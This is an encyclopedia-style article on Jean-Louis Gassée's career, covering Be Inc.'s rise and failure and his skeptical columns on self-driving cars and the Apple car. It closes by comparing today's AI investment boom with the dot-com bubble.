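# Jean-Louis Gassée on AI hype and past technology bubbles

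## Gassée's career, the dot-com boom and the Monday Note

Jean-Louis Gassée (born in Paris in 1944) is a French business executive and columnist. He ran product development at Apple in the late 1980s, founded the operating-system company Be Inc. in 1990, and later became a venture investor. Since 2009 he has contributed to the Monday Note, a newsletter on technology, media and business models. In his columns he has questioned hype, meaning claims that go beyond what a technology can be shown to do, most plainly about self-driving cars. His experience is relevant to the present boom in AI investment because he sold stock to the public during an earlier boom, when he took Be public in July 1999. In October 2001 he signed the letter asking Be's shareholders to dissolve the company.

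### From Hewlett-Packard to Apple

Gassée came into computing through sales. In an interview quoted by Abort Retry Fail, he recalls joining the French arm of Hewlett-Packard in 1968 to launch its first desktop computer. He rose to European sales manager, then left in 1974 for the minicomputer maker Data General, where he ran the French business. In 1981 he joined Apple to start its operation in France.

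He wrote about Hewlett-Packard again in 2018 Monday Note columns on what he called the company's "decomposition" in personal computers. In the passage reprinted in Nexus Decode's *Reflections by Jean-Louis Gassée* (2018), he dates the change to the mid-1970s and ties the rise of Microsoft and Apple to the arrival of affordable 8-bit microprocessors. He had his own trouble with a component at Be.

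In 1985 Gassée helped bring about Steve Jobs's fall at Apple by warning the board that Jobs planned to oust the chief executive, John Sculley. After Jobs left, Sculley gave Gassée the Macintosh division. Gassée also started the small, semi-independent project that became the Newton, a handheld computer with handwriting recognition, which Apple sold from 1993 to 1998. Sculley had already pushed him out in 1990 after disputes over products and pricing.

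Jobs then called Gassée twice, according to a Gassée column excerpted in The Loop's *A short Steve anecdote and the heart wrenching birth of Be* (2019). In the first call, Jobs asked how it felt to be fired, a question Gassée concedes he deserved. In the second, Jobs proposed that they work together at NeXT, his new computer company. Gassée declined because he thought he lacked the emotional strength to work for Jobs, and he started his own company.

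### Bubbles and the dot-com boom

A bubble is a rise in prices and investment that later earnings cannot justify, usually followed by a crash. Investors who see prices rising buy in the hope of selling for more. Higher prices let more companies raise money by issuing shares, and unprofitable companies can cover their losses by issuing more. When new buyers hold back, prices fall, and companies that relied on selling shares run out of cash, including some whose products work well. A bubble is therefore weak evidence about whether the underlying technology will last.

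The dot-com boom was a surge of investment in internet companies in the late 1990s. According to the law firm WilmerHale's review *Internet IPOs Conclude Sensational Year in 1999*, internet companies made 289 initial public offerings that year and raised $24.66 billion, up from 42 offerings and $1.96 billion in 1998. The average internet share ended 1999 266% above its offering price, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted heavily toward technology companies, rose 86%. The index peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002. Many of the new companies had closed by then, although internet use kept growing throughout.

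### BeOS and the Apple offers

Gassée founded Be with Steve Sakoman, the engineer who had led the Newton team. They wanted to build a new computer and operating system from scratch. In a brochure, the company argued that established systems had grown by adding features to old foundations and so could not exploit cheap advances such as putting several processors in one machine.

Be designed its first machine around AT&T's Hobbit processor, which AT&T dropped in 1993. "We should have seen it coming," Gassée writes in his memoir, *Grateful Geek*, in a passage quoted in The Chip Letter's *Be Grateful, Be Geeky, Be Generous*. He thinks he missed a sign when AT&T became steadily vaguer about its future products. Be started again with the PowerPC processor and launched the BeBox in October 1995. It sold about 1,800 before giving up hardware in early 1997 to concentrate on its operating system, BeOS.

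By then Be had missed its best chance of a sale. In 1996 Apple abandoned its own attempt to modernise the Macintosh operating system and looked for a replacement. It reportedly offered $120 million for Be. OSNews reports that Apple then offered $200 million, while Gassée held out for $275 million. Sound on Sound, writing after Be's end, mentions only an offer of more than $100 million, which Gassée refused as too low. These figures come from the press, and Be was still a private company. Rumours at the time had Be asking for $500 million, which Gassée denied.

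Apple instead bought NeXT for about $429 million, well above the $275 million Gassée wanted, so his price cannot be the whole reason the deal failed. NeXT came with Jobs and a more complete product than BeOS, which could not yet print.

Gassée has since said he is glad of the outcome. Engadget's *Jean-Louis Gassée glad Apple chose NeXTSTEP over his BeOS* reports that, at an event in honour of Jobs, he said he had "hated Apple's management" and described the NeXT deal as Jobs's acquisition of Apple. According to The Chip Letter, he also accepts in his memoir that Apple chose well. He made both judgements in hindsight, and the first at an event where generosity towards Jobs was to be expected. Neither shows what he thought of his asking price in 1996.

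### The flotation

After Jobs returned, Apple stopped licensing other manufacturers to build Macintosh-compatible computers, and Be lost a promising market for BeOS. Be moved BeOS to ordinary PCs with Intel processors, where it competed with Windows.

Be needed money when it went public in July 1999. In the first half of that year it had revenue of $846,000 and used $7.1 million in its operations. At the end of June it held about $3.7 million in cash and short-term investments, enough for roughly three months at that rate. Be had expected to sell its shares at $8 to $10 each, according to its draft prospectus, Be Incorporated (1999). It sold 6 million shares at $6.00 and received about $32.4 million after costs, according to Be Incorporated's *Form 10-Q* (1999).

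Including the existing stock, Be now had about 33.5 million shares. At $6.00 a share, public investors valued the company at about $200 million, the amount Apple had reportedly offered for it three years earlier.

Investors soon paid far more for the shares, which traded between $3.25 and $39.56 in about the first nine months after the flotation, according to Be Incorporated's *Form 10-K* (2000), the annual report for 1999. At the end of February 2000, the shares held by outside investors alone were worth about $350 million. Be's revenue for the whole of 2000 was $480,000.

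### Internet appliances

In January 2000, Be announced that it was moving its resources to internet appliances, simple devices for web and email sold in place of a personal computer. It offered manufacturers a cut-down system called BeIA and made a version of BeOS free for personal use.

Be had a reasonable case for the switch. PCs were expensive and hard to maintain, and many people coming online had never used one. In its annual report, Be compared consumers to a carpenter, who owns several tools rather than a single all-in-one device. It also cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that appliances would grow from 11 million units in 1999 to 89 million in 2004, and their value from $2.4 billion to $17.8 billion. The report gives the annual growth as 33% and 39%, but those figures work out to about 52% and 49%. A larger problem was that IDC's category included games consoles, television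 set-top boxes and handheld devices, so the total could grow quickly even if no one wanted the web terminals and tablets that Be's partners were designing.

Many informed people shared the expectation. In *Start-ups, stalwarts push info appliances*, Webster (2000) relayed CNET's account of the February launch, where Be showed BeIA running on a Compaq terminal and an observer marvelled at how many companies saw appliances as the next big growth category. In *A Taxonomy of Internet Appliances*, Gillett, Lehr and colleagues (2000) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected such devices to make up a growing share of the equipment people used to go online.

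Gassée promoted the idea himself. That June he announced a mobile BeIA device for the autumn on CNBC's website, according to The Register's *BeOS goes mobile, announces Gassée (we think)* (2000). Compaq's appliance had just won a design award from *Business Week*, according to the same article, though Compaq had yet to release it.

Be had told investors in the annual report that its agreements with Compaq and other manufacturers generally contained no minimum purchase requirement, so a partnership could make news without committing the manufacturer to buy any copies of BeIA. Sony released a BeIA device, the eVilla, in 2001 and stopped shipping it after two months, according to *Stardate 20010830.1231* (2001), a post on the personal blog USS Clueless.

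### The sale to Palm

By then Be was already trying to sell its business. Its management and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had contacted 35 companies, and only Palm, the maker of handheld organisers, pursued a deal. Be Incorporated's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2001), which put the sale to shareholders, lists among the directors' reasons "the unenthusiastic response by consumers to early Internet appliances" and a market they expected to keep growing at "an anemic rate".

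Palm paid in its own shares, worth $11 million when the sale closed on 13 November 2001. Be sold them the same day for about $10.1 million in cash, according to Be Incorporated's *Current Report* (2001). The $11 million price was 5.5% of Apple's reported higher offer of $200 million and 4% of the $275 million Gassée had wanted. The directors thought shareholders might eventually receive up to 10 cents a share. On 15 March 2002, the day Be's dissolution took effect and its shares left the Nasdaq, outside investors' holdings were worth about $5.4 million, according to the company's *Form 10-K for period ended 12/31/2002*. That was about 1.5% of their value two years earlier.

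### How much the crash explains

Be's troubles began before the dot-com crash, although its fall resembles a dot-com failure. By the time share prices began to fall in March 2000, Be had already lost almost $52 million over the three years to the end of 1999, with the yearly loss rising from $10.4 million to $24.5 million. It had also stopped making computers and had largely given up on supporting itself with BeOS on the desktop.

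Be's desktop business failed mainly because of distribution. Most people use whatever operating system comes with their PC, so Be needed manufacturers to install BeOS. Gassée proposed that they sell dual-boot machines, which carry two operating systems and let the user pick one at start-up. Hitachi was one of the very few that agreed. Gassée blamed Microsoft. Be sued Microsoft while in dissolution, alleging that its contracts kept manufacturers from selling dual-boot machines and that it had pressed Compaq not to market an appliance with Be. Microsoft settled in 2003 for $23.25 million, more than twice what Palm had paid for Be's technology. The settlement does not establish whether the allegations were true.

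Others blamed Be itself. A columnist at ITBusiness.ca argued that the company should have spent nearly all its time winning over software developers and had wasted its effort on the dual-boot idea. *Stardate 20010803.0712* (2001), an entry on the blog USS Clueless, praised the system but said it had too few applications. Both complaints are hard to separate from Gassée's own, because developers write for systems that people have, and few people had BeOS. People who wanted an alternative to Windows increasingly chose Linux, which was free.

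The crash is a more plausible explanation for the failure of the appliances, but not a strong one. The 2001 slump probably hurt sales of an extra device for the home, but demand was missing before then. On the day Be went public, when money was plentiful, CNET described the appliance market as "nearly nonexistent so far", in a report excerpted in Linux Today's *Be goes public, but doubts persist about its future*.

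The crash clearly affected Be's ability to raise money. On 18 January 2000 Be said it was considering another public offering, according to a press release carried in MacTech's *Be Shifts Resources to Focus on Internet Appliance Market* (2000). The directors later told shareholders that they had looked for capital since early 2000 and found none on acceptable terms. Be lost $21.2 million in 2000 and could not go long without new capital. By the end of September 2001 it had $2.1 million in cash. The slump had also hurt Palm, Be's only bidder, which took a charge of $268.9 million in a single quarter, largely for inventory it could not sell. The boom probably kept Be going for about two extra years, and the crash then ended any chance of a third. Neither seems to have much affected demand for its products.

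### Investor and columnist

Gassée left Be in January 2002. InternetNews' *Gassee Departs from Be Inc* (2002) quotes him as saying, "This is the normal progression of events in a company that is winding down." He briefly ran a maker of network-testing equipment and became a general partner at the venture capital firm Allegis Capital. In 2004 and 2005 he chaired PalmSource, Palm's software spin-off, where several of Be's engineers still worked.

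Gassée began writing for the Monday Note, a newsletter based in Palo Alto and Paris, in 2009. For years his column was weekly and mostly about Apple. It has since become less frequent. *Monday Note*, a blog listing on ooh.directory, lists 14 posts in 2022 and 11 in 2023, on subjects such as Intel's recovery plan and rumours about Apple. One of the last posts announced *Grateful Geek*, which covers his years in the industry and offers advice on investing and management.

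The lessons he has publicly drawn from Be are mostly practical, and none concerns the stock market. A supplier that becomes vague about its plans may be about to abandon the product, a competitor can block access to customers, and Apple was right to prefer NeXT. The experience did not put him off technology. In the introduction to the memoir, he describes himself as "amazed, occasionally frustrated, and always hopeful" about personal computers after more than fifty years.

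## Self-driving cars and the Apple car, 2017 to 2019

In September 2017 Gassée wrote in the Monday Note that self-driving cars would change almost everything. The same month he argued that nobody knew how to get one down a crowded street on a Sunday afternoon. In 2019 he expressed similar doubts about the car Apple was reportedly developing.

### The self-driving gold rush

In *The SD Cars Gold Rush Winner*, Gassée (2017) called self-driving cars the industry's new gold rush, after personal computers and smartphones. He compared their likely effects to those of the Silk Road, the railways and air travel. Drawing on an essay by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, he expected self-driving cars to change car design, urban planning, insurance, shopping, energy and tobacco sales. He added work and "mating rituals" to Evans's list.

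Gassée was much less impressed by the companies' publicity. News reports described Ford's self-driving cars delivering Domino's pizzas, but he quoted the detail that a Ford engineer would drive each car while researchers studied the last 50 feet of the delivery. The trial could show how people collect a pizza from a car, but not whether the car could drive itself.

Elon Musk had boasted that Tesla held 1.3 billion miles of driving data. Gassée asked what the number measured, since Tesla did not offer the data for inspection. He also noted that the director of Tesla's Autopilot system had resigned in December 2016. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Musk had been promoting features the director thought Tesla's cars could not support, even with better hardware. The director's successor left six months later.

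Gassée thought Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was in the best position. It had the most road experience, a serious simulator, Google's maps and computing, and plenty of money. He imagined it licensing its software to carmakers, as Microsoft had licensed Windows to PC makers. At $1,000 for each of the world's 1.1 billion cars, the licenses would bring in $1.1 trillion over a long replacement cycle. Alphabet's yearly revenue was then about $100 billion. He promised to explain the scenario's "many flaws" in a later column.

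### Level 4 and Level 5

The industry grades self-driving cars by level, as Evans explains in *Steps to autonomous cars*. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with speed and steering while a person drives. At Level 3, the car drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set areas or conditions, such as one city in good weather. A Level 5 car needs no human driver anywhere a person could drive.

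Gassée wrote that Google had chosen to go straight for Level 5 because drivers pay less attention the more a car does for itself, which leaves them least prepared when it needs help. He credited this reasoning to Google's co-founder Larry Page. Google had seen drivers stop paying attention in an experiment in which it lent self-driving cars to employees for their commutes. Cameras recorded some employees climbing into the back seat while the car was moving, according to press accounts collected in *Techno-hype part 1* (2017) on DSHR's Blog.

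The blog's author, David Rosenthal, explained why better software would not fix this. Waymo's cars at the time drove about 5,000 miles between human interventions. If people used cars three times as good for everyday driving, an owner would have to take over less than once a year, or perhaps 50 times in a lifetime. Each time, an owner with almost no recent driving practice would face a situation too complex for the software. Rosenthal concluded that self-driving taxis might arrive in restricted urban areas within five years, but that a replacement for the family car was much further off.

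Waymo was testing Level 4 cars near Phoenix that autumn. How accurate Gassée's prediction looks depends heavily on the level of automation used to judge it.

### The Sunday street

In a passage excerpted by The Loop, Gassée asks readers to picture a street at one o'clock on a Sunday, with crowded sidewalks and slow traffic. Pedestrians have the right of way but sometimes let a few cars through, and drivers wait their turn. People use eye contact, nods and hand signals to settle who goes next, and this mostly works.

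He then imagines a self-driving car in the scene and asks whether software can reproduce "eye contact and stuttering restraint", and whether the car could acknowledge a nod or negotiate a turn with a human driver. He answers, "No, we can't," and sees no way to overcome such "mundane" challenges.

A self-driving car has to do more than avoid people, because one that always gives way could wait a very long time at a busy crossing. To get through, it may have to edge forward and judge who will stop for it. Human drivers make that judgement without thinking, so a demonstration on an open road can easily leave it out.

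Gassée distinguishes how much a technology will matter from when it will arrive. A Level 5 car, which can replace a human driver everywhere, has to handle ordinary crowded streets. If no one knows how to make it do that, no one can reliably promise a date, however large the eventual benefits. The MetaFilter post *The winding road to fully automated cars passes more milestones* (2017) quotes his conclusion that Level 5 is "not likely to happen any time soon". He cited Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving car project, who had said in 2016 that it might take as long as 30 years.

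The roboticist Rodney Brooks had a similar worry. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, he describes walking along a dark country road and getting out of the way of an approaching car because he cannot tell whether the driver has seen him. He writes that in a city, much of the interaction between pedestrians and drivers is social.

Brad Templeton, who has long written about robotic cars, thought the problem could be solved. In Brad Ideas' *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, he points out that a self-driving car looks in all directions all the time. Pedestrians use eye contact partly to check that a driver has noticed them, so they may not need it with a car that always does. This argument works well for Brooks's country road but less well for Gassée's street, where people also use eye contact to decide who goes first, and Templeton himself expected pedestrians to take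 advantage of cars that always stop.

Gassée's step from "we have no path" to "not any time soon" is also open to question. Asking whether engineers can "algorithmicize" a nod suggests that someone has to write down the rules of the street, but a system trained on large amounts of recorded driving can learn some of them without anyone writing them down.

### Autonomy place by place

In March 2018 Evans published his essay on the levels, which amounts to a reply to Gassée, though it does not mention him. Phoenix is easier to drive in than San Francisco, which is easier than Naples or Moscow. Evans argues that cars will therefore drive themselves in some places well before they can do it everywhere, and that companies will use them there without waiting for Level 5. A truck might drive itself on the highway, which makes up 80% to 90% of a long-haul journey, and leave the city streets at either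 end to a person.

On this view, when self-driving cars will arrive is a poor question, because the answer depends on where they are and what they are for. Evans doubted that there would be a single moment when the first autonomous car went on sale. He conceded that passengers need to know for certain whether they can go to sleep in the back. They can know this in a taxi that stays inside its area, but a family car that drives itself for only part of a trip has the problem that worried Page.

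Gassée had already quoted a similar idea from a report of Urmson's talk, that early commercial cars "might well be limited to certain geographies and weather conditions". Evans and Gassée could therefore both be right about Level 5, but they differ on how much a company can achieve without it.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo admitted riders gradually at first. By mid-October anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could download the app and hail a car, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026).

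Waymo says little about the size of its fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco region, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for the ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars.

September 2026 was Waymo's busiest month in California, which publishes ride counts. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

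These numbers are hard to reconcile with Gassée's claim that self-driving cars had no way past the problem of crowded streets. Waymo's two largest fleets work in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and they could hardly complete 51,000 rides a day in California if they got stuck wherever pedestrians and drivers mix. One Foot Tsunami's *Driverless Cars in the Wild* (2024), an eyewitness account from two years earlier, describes driverless cars making their way down crowded streets, some with nobody inside. Gassée was wrong about this, as became clear in less than seven years. The ride totals do not measure how smoothly the cars negotiate with people or how often they simply wait, but a taxi service can evidently work even if its cars cannot exchange nods with people as human drivers do.

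Ride counts don't show whether driverless cars are safe. That requires comparing injuries per mile in driverless and human-driven cars on the same kinds of road. The early figures that Rosenthal quoted in 2017 were encouraging, with one at-fault accident in more than two million miles. They also showed more accidents in total than most experienced drivers have, largely because people ran into the back of Waymo's cautious cars. Those figures are too old and cover too few miles to establish the safety of today's service, which carries passengers with no one at the wheel. One Foot Tsunami mentions a Waymo car that a Phoenix police officer pulled over for driving into oncoming traffic.

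Gassée's doubts about Level 5 have held up better. Waymo still grows by adding territory. In one week of October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Twelve of the regions in Bloomberg's estimates together covered about 3,900 square kilometres, less than a tenth of one percent of US land area. Those regions hold a much larger share of the population, so the service matters more than its area suggests, but it is still Level 4. Urmson's 30 years would run to 2046.

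He was also right to distrust the promised dates. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars in less than five years. Ford said in 2016 that it would deploy a self-driving service at scale by 2021, but its next chief executive lowered expectations a year later. DSHR's Blog quotes both examples.

The comparison with Microsoft has not proved accurate so far. Waymo mainly runs taxis rather than collecting a fee on other companies' cars. Nearly half the miles it drives in California are without a passenger, a cost it would have avoided by licensing its software instead.

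### The Apple car

Gassée had dismissed the Apple car well before these columns. In a February 2015 piece, reprinted by Robotics 24/7 as *The Fantastic Apple Car Is a Fantasy*, he traced most of the rumours to a single *Wall Street Journal* story about a project called Titan. Other outlets had rewritten the story or added scraps of supposed evidence, such as a manager hired from Mercedes-Benz and vans covered in cameras. Gassée thought the manager probably worked on CarPlay, Apple's in-car software, and the vans were probably collecting data for Apple's maps.

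His main objection was economic. Ford had just earned $835 million on quarterly sales of $34 billion, a margin of about 2.5%, while Apple had made a record profit of $18 billion. Batteries, a large part of an electric car's cost, improved far more slowly than computer chips. Cars also need heavy servicing, unlike small devices. On autonomy, he cited "countless intractable exceptions", including heavy rain, snow and last-minute detours. He mocked believers' reasoning as "It'll work because it'd be really great if it did".

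By June 2019 the project was harder to dismiss. Apple had cut just over 200 people from it that January, and a spokesperson had confirmed that the company had a team working on autonomous systems, according to a CNBC report quoted in iMore's *Project Titan*. Gassée returned to the subject in a column excerpted in MacDailyNews' *Apple Car dreams*. He began with the 2.55 billion results that Google returned for "Apple Car" and gave three reasons to discount them: the press was an echo chamber, many stories were written to attract clicks, and Apple had its "Reality Distortion Field", a phrase first used for Steve Jobs's ability to make people believe unlikely things.

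Even so, he wrote, "we can't ignore the dream". Apple had talented designers, plenty of money and a reputation for reliable products, and he could imagine an electric car with a clean interface, sold in Apple's shops and serviced by approved repair shops. But he said "sober people" agreed that Level 5 autonomy was decades away, so an Apple car would offer much the same driver assistance as any other. He concluded that Apple was doing research, not building a self-driving car.

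Gassée kept changing his mind about the car as a business. In May 2020 he called it "an attractive fantasy", as quoted by Philip Elmer-DeWitt. In August 2022 he found a reason for Apple to persist, according to excerpts in Tsai's *Apple Car* (2022). Tesla's gross margin had risen from 26.5% to 33%, far above the industry's usual 7% or so. He argued that a profitable share of a $3.8 trillion industry would easily justify Titan's estimated cost of $1 billion a year. A month later he argued the opposite, citing price, the lack of a sales and service network, and technical difficulty. He admitted it was "jarring" to join the people who had predicted failure for the Mac and the iPhone.

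Apple cancelled the project on 27 February 2024, reportedly because the car would have been extremely expensive, with margins too thin to be worth the effort and sales too low to recover the investment. Gassée had raised the problem of margins nine years earlier, but he was wrong to treat the car as little more than a rumour. When a hundred stories trace back to one source, the other ninety-nine add no evidence, but that source may still be right, as the *Journal* was about Titan's existence.

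### The foreword to Luc Julia's book

Gassée also wrote the foreword to Julia and Khayat's *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the English edition of a book published in French in 2019. Luc Julia helped invent Apple's voice assistant Siri and was then a vice-president at Samsung. Both he and Gassée objected to exaggerated claims, so their views are easy to confuse.

Julia objects to the name "artificial intelligence" and would rather "AI" stand for "augmented intelligence". He and Khayat argue that the researchers who adopted the term in 1956 were describing what they wished computers could do. Julia contrasts a child, who can recognise cats after seeing two pictures, with a machine that needs about 100,000, and he claims that a machine trained without pictures of cats at night will almost certainly fail to recognise a cat at night. Image-recognition systems have since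 improved enough to make that example outdated. He also warns that both alarmists and enthusiasts could bring on another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up, as they did in the early 1970s and late 1980s.

Julia was more skeptical of self-driving cars than Gassée. The headline of Colombain (2019), in *Nouveau monde. Luc Julia*, attributes to him the claim that the self-driving car will never exist. In his columns, Gassée put Level 5 autonomy decades away, and in 2017 he had expected the technology to transform daily life. He had also listed Google's leadership in "AI/Machine Learning" among Waymo's advantages, with no sign that he objected to the term.

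## Generative AI and the dot-com comparison, 2023 to 2026

Searches in English and French found no column or interview in which Gassée discusses generative AI. The closest match is the title of a 2023 column, "Apple Rumor Hallucinations. Human Ones.", which borrows "hallucinations", the usual word for a chatbot's confident falsehoods. The column's opening lines, as listed by ooh.directory, are about Apple. The directory lists no Monday Note posts for the year starting 2024, but it says its data may have gaps.

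Many others have called the AI boom a bubble. Pajot (2025) wrote in *L'IA dans sa bulle*, an editorial for the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, that the idea was already commonplace by December 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in *At VivaTech, AI hype gives way to harder questions* that one of the main topics at VivaTech in June 2026, a Paris technology fair with 180,000 attendees, was whether AI investment was paying off.

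### Revenue and use

In late 2025, demand looked like the weak point. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus, a longtime critic of generative AI, cited data from the financial technology firm Ramp, which found that AI use among American firms had jumped to 40% in early 2025 and then levelled off. He also quoted an assessment that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy".

Revenue, however, suggested that spending on AI was still growing. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company expected to end the year with sales running at more than $20 billion a year. Ramp's data may still have been accurate, because the share of firms using AI can stay flat while those firms spend much more on it.

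Few dot-com companies had sales near this scale. But high revenue doesn't guarantee a profit, and some of it can depend on the boom itself. Yahoo's revenue fell by about a third in 2001, largely because many of its advertisers were internet companies that had run out of money. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to start-ups that depend on investors' money, and those customers would spend less after a crash.

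### Profits and debt

Many dot-com companies covered their losses by selling shares, as Be did, and failed when investors stopped buying. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud companies, build most of the data centres for AI. They are in a much stronger position because they have profitable older businesses that could carry them through several bad years.

Large technology companies are now borrowing heavily as well. Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2025, weeks after Meta had sold $30 billion. Some AI financing is also circular, as when a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

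The companies that laid optical fibre during the dot-com boom also borrowed heavily, and several went bankrupt, including Global Crossing and WorldCom in 2002. Debt makes a crash more dangerous because the losses reach lenders as well as shareholders. Marcus notes that David Sacks, a White House adviser, had warned of a recession if generative AI went badly.

### What a crash would leave behind

Optical fibre lasts for decades. The network companies laid far more of it than anyone needed in 2001, and after the crash other companies could buy or rent it cheaply. Investors lost their money, but internet users got cheap capacity for years afterwards.

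AI chips lose their value much faster. A working chip may not be worth running once newer ones do the same job with much less electricity. A crash in AI would therefore leave less equipment that lasts for each dollar spent. The buildings and power connections would remain useful for longer, and so would the trained models, which cost almost nothing to copy.

### Share prices

Profits can keep a company in business through a crash, but they do not protect shareholders who paid too much. After the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq Composite took until 2015 to regain its 2000 peak. Cisco, which makes internet networking equipment, was profitable at the height of the boom and comfortably survived the crash, but its shares did not regain their March 2000 peak until December 2025.

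Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is in a position similar to Cisco's during the dot-com boom. It is very profitable, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Its shares could still fall a long way if its customers cut spending on data centres.

### For and against the parallel

In December 2024, John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, compared OpenAI to Netscape, whose web browser introduced many people to the internet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Netscape's investors were right about the internet but wrong about Netscape, which had no lasting way to keep competitors out. Gruber thinks generative AI will change the world too, but as a commodity that many companies can supply. He therefore calls OpenAI "the epicenter of an investment bubble".

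He has been partly right so far. Anthropic and Google now have models that rival OpenAI's. But customers still pay a great deal for the best models, even though free ones are only months behind, so generative AI is not yet a commodity.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI has been underestimated. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, have risen quickly. The best models solved under 2% of its problems when the research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, and later models have scored higher.

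Rising test scores are good evidence of what AI can do but weaker evidence that AI shares are worth their price, because investors may have expected even faster progress.

Both men could be right. Suppose a company pays $100,000 to rewrite a large program with AI, when a team of engineers would have cost $2 million. The technology would have worked, but the customer would have kept most of the gain. If competition keeps prices that low, AI companies could transform programming and still earn too little to justify what investors paid for their shares.
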